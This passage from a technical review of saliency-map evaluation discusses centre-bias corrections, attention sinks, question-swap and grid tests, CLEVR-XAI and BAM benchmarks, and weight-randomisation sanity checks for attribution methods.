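M(i) and C(i) are the weights of the two maps at mark i, and each map's weights must add up to 1. The score is in bits per mark. The centre map scores 0, and a score of 1 means the explanation typically gives the marked places twice as much weight as the centre map does. In the example with two squares, a map of the true probabilities scores 2.3 bits for a mark on the middle square and 3.2 bits for one on the outer square. Kümmerer and colleagues also proved that the true probabilities have the best expected score, so this measure doesn't reward ranking the outer square first.

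*DeepGaze IIE* (2021), a later gaze model, uses information gain as its main measure. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge had earlier applied this measure to 463 photographs in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?* (2014), calculating gain relative to a uniform map. The blurred gaze of other viewers of the same photograph predicted where a person looked with a gain of 2.1 bits. Gaze on other photographs, which reflects only position, provided 0.89 bits, or 42% of that. The best salience model reached 1.29 bits, about a third of the way from the position-only map to the gaze of other viewers. Many salience models did worse than position alone until the researchers added a centre preference to them.

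The formula heavily penalizes empty cells, because the logarithm of a weight near zero is a large negative number. In the data from Bylinskii and colleagues, one viewer's gaze map scored −8.49 bits, far below the uniform map's −1.24, because the viewer had not looked everywhere others did. Mixing a small uniform weight into every map avoids this, provided one chooses the amount using separate pictures.

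A map without a centre preference can score below zero even if it contains useful information about the picture. One solution is to fit the best combination of the explanation and the centre map on pictures not used for scoring, then measure how much better the combination scores than the centre map alone. The combined map serves only to measure this gain, so it need not be presented as an explanation.

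| Measure | Score of a centre map | Effect of adding a centre preference to a map | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | about 0 | little or none | the control map may miss part of the positional pattern |
| Shuffled AUC | 0.5 | usually lowers the score | maps that avoid the middle gain an advantage |
| Information gain | 0 | usually raises the score | empty cells can outweigh everything else |

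Partial correlation seems the best default for scoring attention maps and saliency explanations. It doesn't require their values to be probabilities, and the score depends little on whether a map already has a centre bias.

### Gaze compared with six models

Christian and colleagues applied partial correlation to a much better set of baselines than the one from 2016. They recorded the gaze of 49 students looking at 200 photographs that contained people. In the Describe task, 22 of the students described the scene. In the Social task, the other 27 chose a person in the photograph and described what that person was paying attention to.

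Christian and colleagues trained four captioning models by pairing each of two encoders with each of two decoders. The encoder turns the photograph into 196 sets of features on a 14-by-14 grid, and the decoder writes the caption. One encoder was a convolutional network (CNN), which builds up features from neighbouring pixels, and the other was a vision transformer (ViT). One decoder was an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary from word to word, and the other was a transformer. All four models were trained on the same captions. The researchers also tested two large models they had not trained, Molmo 7B-D and Qwen3.5 9B.

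Their centre map was an average-annotation map, the mean gaze on the other 199 photographs. Other baselines were edge strength, three salience models, a mask of the people, and blobs on their faces. The table gives each map's score as a percentage of the agreement between two people, before and after controlling for the centre map. The researchers corrected the human ceiling in the same way.

| Map | Describe, raw | Describe, controlled | Social, raw | Social, controlled |
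|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre map | 94 | −3 | 74 | −2 |
| GBVS | 92 | 21 | 76 | 20 |
| Spectral residual | 77 | 72 | 68 | 60 |
| Edge strength | 80 | 66 | 67 | 53 |
| Mask of people | 80 | 72 | 98 | 92 |
| CNN-LSTM | 89 | 54 | 89 | 68 |
| ViT-LSTM | 83 | 63 | 81 | 66 |
| CNN-Transformer | 61 | 48 | 74 | 54 |
| ViT-Transformer | 48 | 36 | 57 | 52 |
| Molmo | 94 | 89 | 86 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5 | 66 | 32 | 76 | 54 |

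In the Describe task, the centre map beat all four trained models on the raw score. GBVS came close to it, which is unsurprising since the two maps correlate at 0.93, and after the correction GBVS fell from first to last among the three salience models. (The third, Itti-Koch, kept 41%.)

The correction also reduced the LSTM decoder's lead over the transformer. With the CNN encoder in the Describe task, the lead shrank from 28 percentage points to 6 and was no longer statistically significant, so most of it had come from position. With the ViT encoder, the lead fell only from 35 points to 27, so position can't explain the decoder effect in general.

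Christian and colleagues conclude that their models carry information about individual images that the centre map cannot supply. They do, but so do edge strength and spectral residual, and in the Describe task both baselines kept a higher percentage than any of the four trained models. This comparison slightly favours the baselines, because they were scored with their best blur. Blurring raised the models' raw scores by 4 to 14 points. It might put ViT-LSTM ahead of edge strength, but probably not CNN-LSTM, which gained only about 4 points from it in this task.

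Molmo's map is the clearest success, since it kept nearly all its agreement with people when the centre map was the control. But it was also the most edge-like of the model maps and correlated at 0.56 with spectral residual. Putting the averages into the formula with spectral residual as the control instead reduces Molmo's score in the Describe task from 94% to roughly 70%. Fine detail therefore seems to explain more of Molmo's agreement than position does, though most of the agreement remains after either correction.

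Molmo's map also comes from a single attention head, which the researchers chose out of 784 for its match with human gaze. They chose it using separate photographs, so chance contributed little to its score. The result shows that Molmo contains a head that matches human gaze well, not that its attention as a whole does. Each LSTM model has only one map, so the researchers could not make a similar selection there.

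In the Social task, correcting for position does not solve the main problem. A mask of people reached 98% of the ceiling and kept 92% after the correction, more than any model, even though it contains no information about which person a viewer chose or what that person was looking at. The control for this task needs to include the mask as well as the centre map.

These results can also be used to check the shortcut used for the Judd map, which was to apply the formula to averages. For CNN-LSTM in the Describe task, the shortcut gives 0.116, while the calculation for each photograph gave 0.109. For GBVS, the figures are 0.034 and 0.042. The estimate of 0.22 for the Judd map is therefore probably about right.

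### Attention that favours the border

All these corrections grew out of a concern that maps score too high because they favour the middle. Attention in many current vision-language models has the opposite tendency, as the comparison with the Visual-CoT boxes by Berger and colleagues showed. They averaged the attention over all layers, heads and generated words, and their measure is

enrichment = share of attention on a set of patches / share of all patches in that set.

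A value of 1 means that the patches receive exactly the attention their number would predict.

| Source of the map | Border ring | All other patches | Most enriched patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64 (top left corner) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29 (bottom left corner) |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79 (top right corner) |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86 (top right corner) |
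| Human boxes | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87 (not on the border) |

InternVL uses a 16-by-16 grid, so 60 of its 256 patches (23%) lie on the border. These patches receive about 28% of the attention. The bottom left corner accounts for only about an eighth of the excess, so other border patches must also receive more than their share.

One cause of such peaks is the *attention sink*, a token that receives a lot of attention whatever the model is writing about. The weights in an attention head must add up to 1, so some tokens receive weight even when none are relevant. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied sinks among the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B and similar models. Within a picture, the same irrelevant patches received high attention whether the word was "knife" or "cup". Their tokens had extreme values in a few fixed positions of their internal vectors. The token that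 marks the start of the text, a well-known sink in language models, has extreme values in the same positions. Kang and colleagues therefore classify a token as a sink if the largest value in those positions is at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector. Removing the visual sinks did not noticeably harm the model's performance.

A bright patch at a sink is therefore poor evidence that the output depended on that part of the picture. However, it isn't clear that all sinks are dispensable. Some arise in the language model and others in the vision encoder, which processes the image first. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model makes little use of the encoder's sinks and develops its own, whose vectors are almost the same from one image to the next. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) argues instead that the encoder's sinks help to guide the output.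 In the four models it tested, they received between about 3 and 30 times as much attention as ordinary visual tokens. But attention weights alone can't establish that these sinks affect the output, since the sinks that Kang and colleagues removed also had high weights.

For maps like these, a correction for position may need to *raise* the score. Suppose a model's attention correlates at only 0.10 with human evidence and at −0.30 with the centre map, while the human evidence correlates at 0.45 with the centre map. The partial correlation is

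(0.10 + 0.30 × 0.45) / √((1 − 0.30²) × (1 − 0.45²)) = 0.28.

The attention does follow the evidence to some extent, but its preference for the border hides this in the raw score.

A more direct correction is to divide the attention on each patch by the model's average attention on that patch over many pictures. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models*, start from this idea. In LLaVA-1.5, attention rises steadily from the top of the picture to the bottom, because the language model favours tokens that come late in the sequence. Their method fits a smooth curve to the average and divides by that:

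corrected attention = a(i) / (μ × e^(σ × i/L)),

where a(i) is the attention on token i, L is the number of visual tokens, and μ and σ set the height and steepness of the curve. It also sets attention to zero on padding, the blank area added to make a picture square.

Zhao and colleagues tested the corrected attention by using it to choose which visual tokens to keep when discarding the rest to save computation. With 128 tokens left, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 0.4 to 2.9 points for all six methods they tried. The corrected weights evidently identified the tokens the model needed better, although this is not a test against human evidence. Their curve can only rise or fall along the sequence, so it wouldn't remove peaks at the corners. Dividing by the average for each patch would work better for the four models that Berger and colleagues tested.

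Dividing an attention map by the average map magnifies noise on patches that rarely receive attention, because their averages are small. If most of the pictures have their subject in the middle, the average also includes attention that belonged there, and dividing by it removes some of the model's response to real evidence. A corrected map also no longer shows where the model attended, so a paper should report the raw score alongside the corrected one.

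### When the evidence really is in the middle

Bylinskii and colleagues show a picture of a person hanging from a parachute. The person is near the middle, where the centre map already has high values, so a salience model gains information over the centre map mainly on the parachute. If the question were about the person, a correction for position would give an explanation little credit for correctly highlighting the person.

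When a person is in the middle of the picture, a model that finds the person and a model that always favours the middle produce much the same map. Raw scores give both models full credit, and correcting for position removes most of it. No formula can avoid this loss. Partial correlation is less severe than it may appear, though, because a map identical to the human map still scores 1. Dividing by the corrected human ceiling also accounts for people agreeing less once position is removed. In the Describe task of Christian and colleagues, that ceiling fell only from 0.248 to 0.203, so most of the agreement between viewers did not depend on the average gaze map.

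Pictures with the evidence in different places can distinguish the two models. *Center Bias Does Not Account for the Advantage of Meaning Over Salience* compares how well image salience and maps of meaningful regions predict gaze in scenes that reduce viewers' tendency to look at the middle. The meaning maps still predict gaze better. With an existing dataset, one can score central and off-centre evidence separately and report the average-annotation map's score for each group. Unlike the step Das and colleagues took, this keeps the central cases and provides a baseline suited to the off-centre ones.

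Cropping takes even less work, because it needs no new annotation. Cutting off the right-hand third of a photograph moves a player from the middle to three-quarters of the way across, and the human marks move with the player. The test should use only pictures in which the crop leaves all the evidence in view and the model's answer unchanged. A map that located the player will shift with the player, while one that reflects a preference for the centre or the border will stay in the same place on the grid.

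## Changing the question or class while keeping the image

Corrections for position and salience remove only what the control maps capture, so a sceptic can always argue that a better salience model would explain more of the score. Asking a second question about the same picture avoids this problem because it needs no control map. A centre map, an edge map, a salience map and a mask of the people are the same for both questions. If an explanation matches the evidence for its own question better than the evidence for the other one, the extra agreement must come from the question.

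### The matched-minus-mismatched test

1. Choose two questions about one picture whose evidence lies in different places, and collect human evidence for each.
2. Make the explanation's map for each question.
3. Score both maps against both sets of evidence, which gives four scores.
4. Average the two scores where the map and the evidence belong to the same question, and subtract the average of the other two.
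5. Repeat this for many pictures and average the differences.

Write M₁ and M₂ for the two maps, H₁ and H₂ for the two sets of evidence, and s for any measure of overlap. Then

difference = ½ × [s(M₁,H₁) + s(M₂,H₂)] − ½ × [s(M₁,H₂) + s(M₂,H₁)].

For a map that doesn't depend on the question, M₁ and M₂ are the same, so both brackets contain the same two numbers and the difference is exactly zero.

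Take the photograph of a player with a racket, divided into 100 squares. Suppose the player and racket fill 20 squares and the floor fills 30. This table gives the share of each map's weight in the two regions:

| Map | Player and racket | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Image salience | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Explanation for "Which game is being played?" | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Explanation for "What type is the surface?" | 0.25 | 0.30 |

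The salience map has a matched score of (0.70 + 0.10)/2 = 0.40, well above the uniform map's 0.25. Its mismatched score is also 0.40, so the difference is zero. The explanation has a lower matched score, (0.45 + 0.30)/2 = 0.375, but its mismatched score is only (0.15 + 0.25)/2 = 0.20. The difference of 0.175 is due entirely to the question.

The test needs both questions because, with only the question about the game, the salience map would score 0.70 on the right evidence and 0.10 on the wrong evidence. That gap of 0.60 would be twice the explanation's gap.

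For the share of weight inside the evidence, the formula simplifies to

difference = ½ × sum of (M₁ − M₂) × (H₁ − H₂) over all squares,

where H is 1 on marked squares and 0 elsewhere. Only squares that people marked for one question but not the other contribute. If the two sets of evidence overlap heavily, even a perfect explanation will get a small difference, so the human ceiling should come from the same test, with a second person's maps in place of the explanation's.

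A positive difference shows that the map depends on the question, but perhaps only on the type of question. A map that averages the annotations for similar questions would pass the test without using the image, so the test should include it as a baseline.

One can also reverse the test by keeping the question and changing the picture. Park and colleagues included 6,800 pairs in VQA-X, each with one question and two similar pictures that have different answers. They chose these pairs partly to test whether explanations depend on the picture or just on the type of question. For "Is this a zoo?", their model's map highlights a field in one picture and a fence in the other. They present such pairs as examples, but one could score them with the same formula. A map based only on the question type would score zero, while a salience map could score above zero, so an explanation should pass both versions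 of the test.

### Describing a scene or someone's attention

Christian and colleagues measured how much maps change between their two captioning tasks, describing the scene and describing what someone in it is paying attention to. For each photograph, they computed the rank correlation between the maps for the two tasks. The correlation was 0.658 for people's average maps, 0.745 and 0.767 for the two LSTM models' maps, and 0.344 and 0.349 for the two Transformer models' maps. The LSTM models' maps, which were closest to human gaze, therefore changed least with the task.

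People look at many of the same places in both tasks, so high agreement with people on both is poor evidence that a map responds to the task. The two human average maps correlate at 0.658, and a fixed map halfway between them would correlate at √((1 + 0.658)/2) = 0.91 with each.

The LSTM maps may be less rigid than the comparison with the human figure of 0.658 suggests. Different people did the two tasks, so differences between individuals lower the human figure but not the models' figures. Based on how well viewers agreed within each task, the two group averages have reliabilities of about 0.91 and 0.88. Dividing 0.658 by the square root of their product corrects for this and gives about 0.74, almost the same as the lower of the two LSTM figures. However, the LSTM maps are so flat that at most about a tenth of their weight can have moved between tasks.

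The Transformer models' maps clearly changed more, but the changes may not have matched those in human gaze, since random changes would also lower the correlation. Testing this would require also scoring each map against the gaze from the other task.

The comparison also changes both the task and the models' training. These models receive a picture but no question. The maps for describing the scene come from models trained on general captions, and the maps for the other task come from the same models after further training on captions about people's attention. Some of the change in the maps may be a side effect of that further training.

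### Searching and free viewing

Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, scored models' maps for 4,887 photographs against human gaze from both the same task and a different one. Ten people had searched the photographs for an object such as a clock or a bottle, and another ten had looked at them freely to prepare for a memory test. Zhang gave two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, similar instructions and had them write out the coordinates of the places they would examine. Each map blurs together up to five points from each of 20 answers.

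The table shows average Pearson correlations with human gaze. The last column is the matched-minus-mismatched difference, calculated from the other four.

| Model and pictures | Search map, search gaze | Search map, free gaze | Free map, free gaze | Free map, search gaze | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, object present | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Gemma, object present | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
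| Qwen, object absent | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, object absent | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.16 |

When the object was in the picture, the models were instructed to point to it and people tended to look straight at it, so the large differences may show only that the models can find a named object. The pictures without the object are a stricter test, because a model has to infer where the missing object, such as a bottle, would plausibly be.

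For comparison, Zhang quotes earlier scores on the same collection for the gaze model DeepGaze II, whose map doesn't depend on the task. It scored 0.46 on free viewing and 0.24 on search with the object present. Its free-viewing score is about as good as the language models', but its matched-minus-mismatched difference would be zero. The test needs both halves because, on free viewing alone, DeepGaze II has a gap of 0.22 between the right and the wrong gaze, larger than Qwen's 0.13.

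Zhang also subtracted each free-viewing map from the search map of the same picture, for people and for models, and correlated the human differences with the model differences. This is close to the simplified formula above, except that the correlation does not measure how large the changes are. The average correlation was 0.53 for Qwen and 0.49 for Gemma with the object present, and 0.31 and 0.25 with it absent. Even in the weakest case, 87% of pictures had a positive correlation.

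These scores are for the points that the models output, not for the models' attention weights. They show that the models can predict where people look under different instructions, but they don't explain why a model gave a particular output.

A supplementary analysis did use attention weights. For search, Zhang took the attention from the object's name to the image, subtracted the attention from the rest of the prompt, and gave more influence to heads that concentrated on a few places. For free viewing, Zhang used the attention from the word "remember". The resulting maps matched human gaze less well than the named points did, but they still matched gaze from their own task better than gaze from the other task.

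I'd put less weight on this result because the search and free-viewing maps came from different layers. Zhang chose the layers for each task by how well their maps agreed with human gaze on 54 separate pictures. For Qwen, these were layers 26 to 44 for search and layer 24 for free viewing. If layer 24's maps resemble free-viewing gaze whatever the prompt, the maps would match their own tasks better even if the instructions had no effect. Comparing maps from the same layers under both prompts would show whether the instructions matter.

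Position may also explain part of the differences between tasks. People favoured the centre in both tasks, while the models did so only in free viewing. A useful baseline would be to average people's gaze on other pictures, separately for search and free viewing, and score the two averages as if they were a model's maps for those tasks.

### Several photographs in one grid

Collecting human evidence for two questions per picture is expensive. Some researchers avoid this expense by making the pictures themselves, so they know where the relevant region is.

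In the *grid pointing game*, they tile photographs of different classes into one large picture and make a map for each class. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, describe the usual score, which despite the name is not the highest point but the share of positive weight in the right tile:

score = positive weight in the tile of the named class / positive weight in the whole grid.

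For an n-by-n grid, the chance score is 1/n², or 0.25 for four tiles and 0.11 for nine. This is also the average score of any map that doesn't change with the class, such as a centre, edge or salience map, because its shares in the tiles add up to 1. A centre map might put half its weight in the middle tile of a three-by-three grid, but its high score for that tile's class would be offset by lower scores for the other eight.

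Rao and colleagues tested two networks on two-by-two grids of photographs, using only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence. Gradient methods applied to the input pixels did poorly, with positive weight nearly as likely to fall outside the correct tile as inside it. Grad-CAM, applied as usual to the last layer with a spatial grid, did well. But integrated gradients did about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to that same layer, so much of the apparent difference between the methods came from the choice of layer.

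Heavy blurring also helped, and on one of the networks, blurred integrated gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer. Blurring cannot raise the average score of a map that is the same for every class, so noise must have been hiding information about the class in the original map.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) repeats the test with small photographs from ten classes and adds three-by-three grids, where scores were generally lower. The score expected by chance also falls, from 0.25 with four tiles to 0.11 with nine, so a lower score on the larger grid doesn't by itself mean a method is less sensitive to the class.

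A more serious difficulty is that weight in the wrong tile may be faithful to the model. If a grid contains two breeds of dog, the fur in one tile may raise the score for the breed in the other. Rao and colleagues therefore built a version called DiFull, in which the network processes each tile separately and each tile has its own classifier. One tile cannot affect another's output, so any weight outside the right tile must be wrong. They also put the same class in two opposite corners. Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole grid, so it highlighted both copies, although only one could have affected the output.

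Gradient methods scored almost perfectly on DiFull, but this was nearly guaranteed because the gradient with respect to a disconnected tile is zero. DiFull can therefore expose a method that highlights things merely because they look like the class, but it cannot show that a method puts weight in the right places within the correct tile.

### Randomly placed objects

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) argue that changing the question is a better test than changing the class. An ordinary classifier detects the same features whichever class is being explained, and the classes separate only at the last layer, so similar maps for two classes may be accurate. In a question-answering model, the question affects earlier processing, so the maps for two questions should differ more.

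The CLEVR-XAI dataset contains 10,000 computer-generated pictures, each showing three to ten simple shapes at random positions on a grey surface. A typical question is "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", and the software that draws the picture also supplies the sphere's exact outline. For the simpler questions, which concern one object, the target covers 2.6% of the picture on average and all the objects together cover 16%. These percentages are the chance scores for the share of an explanation's weight that falls inside the target or inside all the objects.

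The model answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and Arras and colleagues scored only the maps for correct answers. The last column of the table is the second column divided by the third, which roughly measures how well each method picks out the right object. The first two rows follow from the average sizes of the objects.

| Map | Share on the target | Share on any object | Target's part of the object weight |
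|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Mask of all objects | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Plain gradients | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

(Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative signals on the way back through the network.)

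Most of the methods clearly depend on the question. Integrated gradients puts the largest share of its weight on objects, but this is partly due to the starting image. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the picture and a starting image, here plain grey, so a grey background automatically gets little weight. With a black starting image, the share on the target fell from 0.71 to 0.27.

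Grad-CAM scores three times as high as a uniform map but only about half as high as a mask of all objects. One reason is its low resolution, since the model's last image layer has a 7-by-7 grid and each cell covers more pixels than the average small target. On targets of over 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's share rose to 0.29.

Arras and colleagues chose the settings for each method on the same questions they used for scoring, so the scores show each method at its best. They also had to assume that the model relied on the target object. To check this, they repeated the test with questions about colour, which can be answered only by looking at the object itself, and the scores of the best methods hardly changed.

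Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained two classifiers on the same pictures, one to name the object and the other to name the scene. Their dataset, BAM, contains 100,000 pictures made by pasting an object, such as a dog, at a random place in a scene, such as a bamboo forest. When the object was removed, the object classifier's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, while the scene classifier's rose slightly from 94.0% to 95.5%. The object should therefore get much more weight in the object classifier's map than in the scene classifier's.

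Yang and Kim subtract the object's average weight in the scene classifier's map from its average weight in the object classifier's map. A map that doesn't depend on the model scores zero. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the saliency methods. As they made the object less important to the classifier in small steps, guided backpropagation's map hardly changed and kept showing the outline of the dog.

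They also checked how often the scene classifier's map correctly gives the pasted object less weight than the part of the scene it covers. Chance is about 50%, and Grad-CAM and plain gradients did best. A salience map would probably do worse than chance, because a pasted dog stands out more than the bamboo behind it.

A further test used a dog whose pixels had been altered until adding it to a picture left the classifier's output almost unchanged. Most methods still gave the area much more weight with the dog than without it in over 80% of pictures. Grad-CAM and plain gradients were the exceptions.

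### Why random placement defeats the centre map

If evidence is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture, a centre map does no better than a uniform one. Every picture in CLEVR-XAI also contains several objects placed in the same way, so even if they gathered towards the middle, a centre map would be no more likely to highlight the object in the question than any other.

Placing large objects at random doesn't stop pointing at the centre from beating chance, because the objects have to fit inside the picture. An object a third as wide and a third as tall as the picture covers a ninth of it but includes the exact centre a quarter of the time. The objects in BAM are at least this large, so the centre map fails there because of the comparison between two classifiers on the same picture, not because of random placement.

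### Are these pictures too artificial?

A method that does well on tiled photographs or coloured shapes may still fail on the images it will be used on. A classifier trained on single photographs has never processed four at once, and rendered shapes on a grey surface lack the context that a classifier might use in real images.

Yang and Kim concede that good results on BAM don't guarantee correct maps for natural pictures, but they argue that a method that fails this easier test will probably fail a harder one. Arras and colleagues add that artificial pictures can still be familiar to a model. Their model was trained on pictures of the same kind, and they didn't alter the test pictures. The plain background also lets them rule out most shortcuts, though shadows may still reveal an object's shape.

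The reply works for methods that barely respond to a change of question or class in any test. It works less well for ranking methods, because the tests disagree. Grad-CAM came last in CLEVR-XAI but did well in the grid game and in BAM, while guided backpropagation did well in CLEVR-XAI and poorly in BAM. The size of the evidence probably explains some of the disagreement, since a coarse map can accurately cover a quarter of a picture but not a small sphere. Failing one easy test may therefore reflect the size of the objects more than the quality of the method.

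It makes sense to choose an artificial test whose evidence is about as large as the evidence in the real photographs, and to run it on the same kind of model. If a method passes, the matched-minus-mismatched test can show whether its maps also depend on the question for real photographs.

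## Checking that the map depends on the trained model

A map can change with the question without depending on the model it is supposed to explain. An object detector that marks the racket for one question and the floor for another would get a large matched-minus-mismatched difference without using the question-answering model. To rule this out, researchers keep the picture and question the same and change the model.

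### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two such tests for image classifiers. One checks whether the map depends on the weights that the model learned:

1. Make the map for a picture with the trained classifier.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and make the map again.
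3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They did this in 17 stages for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing. Randomising one layer at a time while leaving the others intact gave similar results.

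The other test checks whether the map depends on the relationship between pictures and labels:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training pictures, so that a 3 may carry the label 7.
2. Train a new network on them until it gets over 95% of these labels right. It can do this only by memorising them, and on new pictures it does no better than guessing.
3. Make maps for the same test pictures with this network and with a normally trained one, and compare them.

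Adebayo and colleagues ran the label test only on the digits and the clothing.

The four similarity measures were the rank correlation of the map values; the rank correlation of their absolute values; the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps patch by patch; and the correlation between the edge directions in the two maps.

| Method | Weights randomised | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
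| Plain gradients | map changes | map changes |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | signs change, but the object stays visible | signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | almost no change | some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM fail. The result for integrated gradients depends on the measure. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the maps stayed similar on the other three measures. Grad-CAM doesn't pass on every measure either, because its maps stayed about as close to the originals by SSIM as those of guided backpropagation did.

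The test should therefore use the same version of the map as the localisation score. If a researcher removes the signs before comparing a map with human evidence, a change in the signs can't count as a pass.

### How a map that ignores the weights can still score well

The model's weights can affect a localisation score only by changing the map. If a method recovers object outlines from the picture alone, and people marked those objects, it will score well even for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues found that the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants changed least in their tests and were also the most similar to the output of an edge detector.

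Adebayo and colleagues use a very small network to show how outlines can arise in a saliency map. The network slides a 3-by-3 filter over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Nine filter positions cover each pixel, and a position is active if its result is not negative. The pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights applied to it at the active positions. In a uniform area, the positions are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, only some are active, so the gradient differs and the outline appears in the map even if the filter is random. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks.

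Integrated gradients can pick out the object because of the starting image, as happens with the grey backgrounds in CLEVR-XAI. The usual starting image is black, so for a white digit on a black background, the map is zero outside the digit. If the digit covers 15% of the picture and people mark exactly the digit, the map puts all its weight on the evidence even if the gradients are pure noise, compared with 15% for a uniform map. A perfect score on such pictures is therefore no evidence that the network learned anything.

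### When the task makes the maps alike

A method can also fail the weight test because of the pictures used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST picture contains only a digit. A trained network and one with random weights may both respond mainly to that digit, in which case accurate maps of the two would look alike. The same could happen with ImageNet pictures, which often show a single object near the middle.

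In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model learns and which pictures the test uses. Yona and Greenfeld propose keeping the picture fixed and averaging the effect of training over several tasks:

effect of training = sum over tasks t of P(t given x) × (S(x, trained on t) − S(x, random)).

S(x, M) is the map for picture x and model M, and P(t given x) is the probability that the picture belongs to task t.

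They then designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on something that a random one would not single out:

- Half the digits lack their lower half, and the network has to tell whole digits from cut ones.
- A picture contains a digit and sometimes a rectangle or an empty circle. One network learns to name the digit and another to name the added shape.
- Two small photographs appear together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label.

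Guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks on all three tasks. On the last two, both its maps and those from plain gradients marked the relevant object.

Yona and Greenfeld present example maps without similarity scores, but the examples are enough to show that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore the weights. Redesigning the task doesn't always help, however. In BAM, which also combines two things in each picture, guided backpropagation kept showing the dog even as the dog became less important. The problem also remains when the method is used on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. If a random network gives nearly the same map, the map can't help anyone find out what the classifier learned.

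Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, because both methods they tested pass when the task is suitable.

### Noise that passes and structure that survives

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) found that the weight test disagrees with tests that cover the highlighted regions and measure how the output changes. On three ImageNet classifiers, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than plain gradients in the weight test but better in the covering test. Binder and colleagues argue that the weight test is at fault.

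One is that it rewards noise. For a patch of two maps A and B, the similarity index is

SSIM = (2μ(A)μ(B) + C₁) / (μ(A)² + μ(B)² + C₁) × (2σ(AB) + C₂) / (σ(A)² + σ(B)² + C₂),

where μ is the mean of a patch, σ² its variance, σ(AB) the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second factor is close to zero whenever the variances are large compared with C₂. Random noise therefore gets an excellent score, and the gradients of deep networks resemble noise. Rank correlation has the same weakness.

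Suppose a method draws an edge map and adds noise with nine times the variance, and the noise changes completely whenever the weights do. The maps before and after randomisation share only the edges, so by the same algebra as for two people's maps, their correlation is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. The method seems to pass the test, although all the useful information in its map comes from the picture. One way to detect this is to compare the trained model's maps for two very slightly altered copies of the picture. If those also correlate at only 0.1, a low correlation after randomisation is weak evidence that the useful part of the map depends on the trained model.

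The index can also be too high, because both factors equal 1 wherever both maps are zero. Two mostly empty maps therefore score as similar even if their bright spots differ. This may be partly why Grad-CAM did poorly on SSIM.

The other reason is that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, nothing above them can, and a faithful map should give the lake little weight both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 of the VGG-16 network, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation still marked the outline of a fish and a golf ball and gave little weight to grass and water.

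Areas that strongly activate the lower layers also usually stay bright in the map when the weights are random, because strong responses tend to outweigh weak ones. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron, and every response in one group is at least five times as large as any in the other. If the weights are random and the stronger group makes a positive contribution, the weaker group has at most about a 6% chance of matching it.

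In some networks, randomising a layer hardly changes the output. ResNets have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes stayed clearly correlated with the original scores. A map that changed completely would misrepresent a model that had mostly stayed the same. The effect on the map also varies by layer. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), a study of maps that explain why a network treats two inputs as similar, randomising one layer alone left a correlation of 0.92 with the original map, while randomising any one of the other three left about 0.1.

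Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps did not change even when every layer was random. The argument about lower layers can't explain this result, though it does explain why a good map may change only a little at first.

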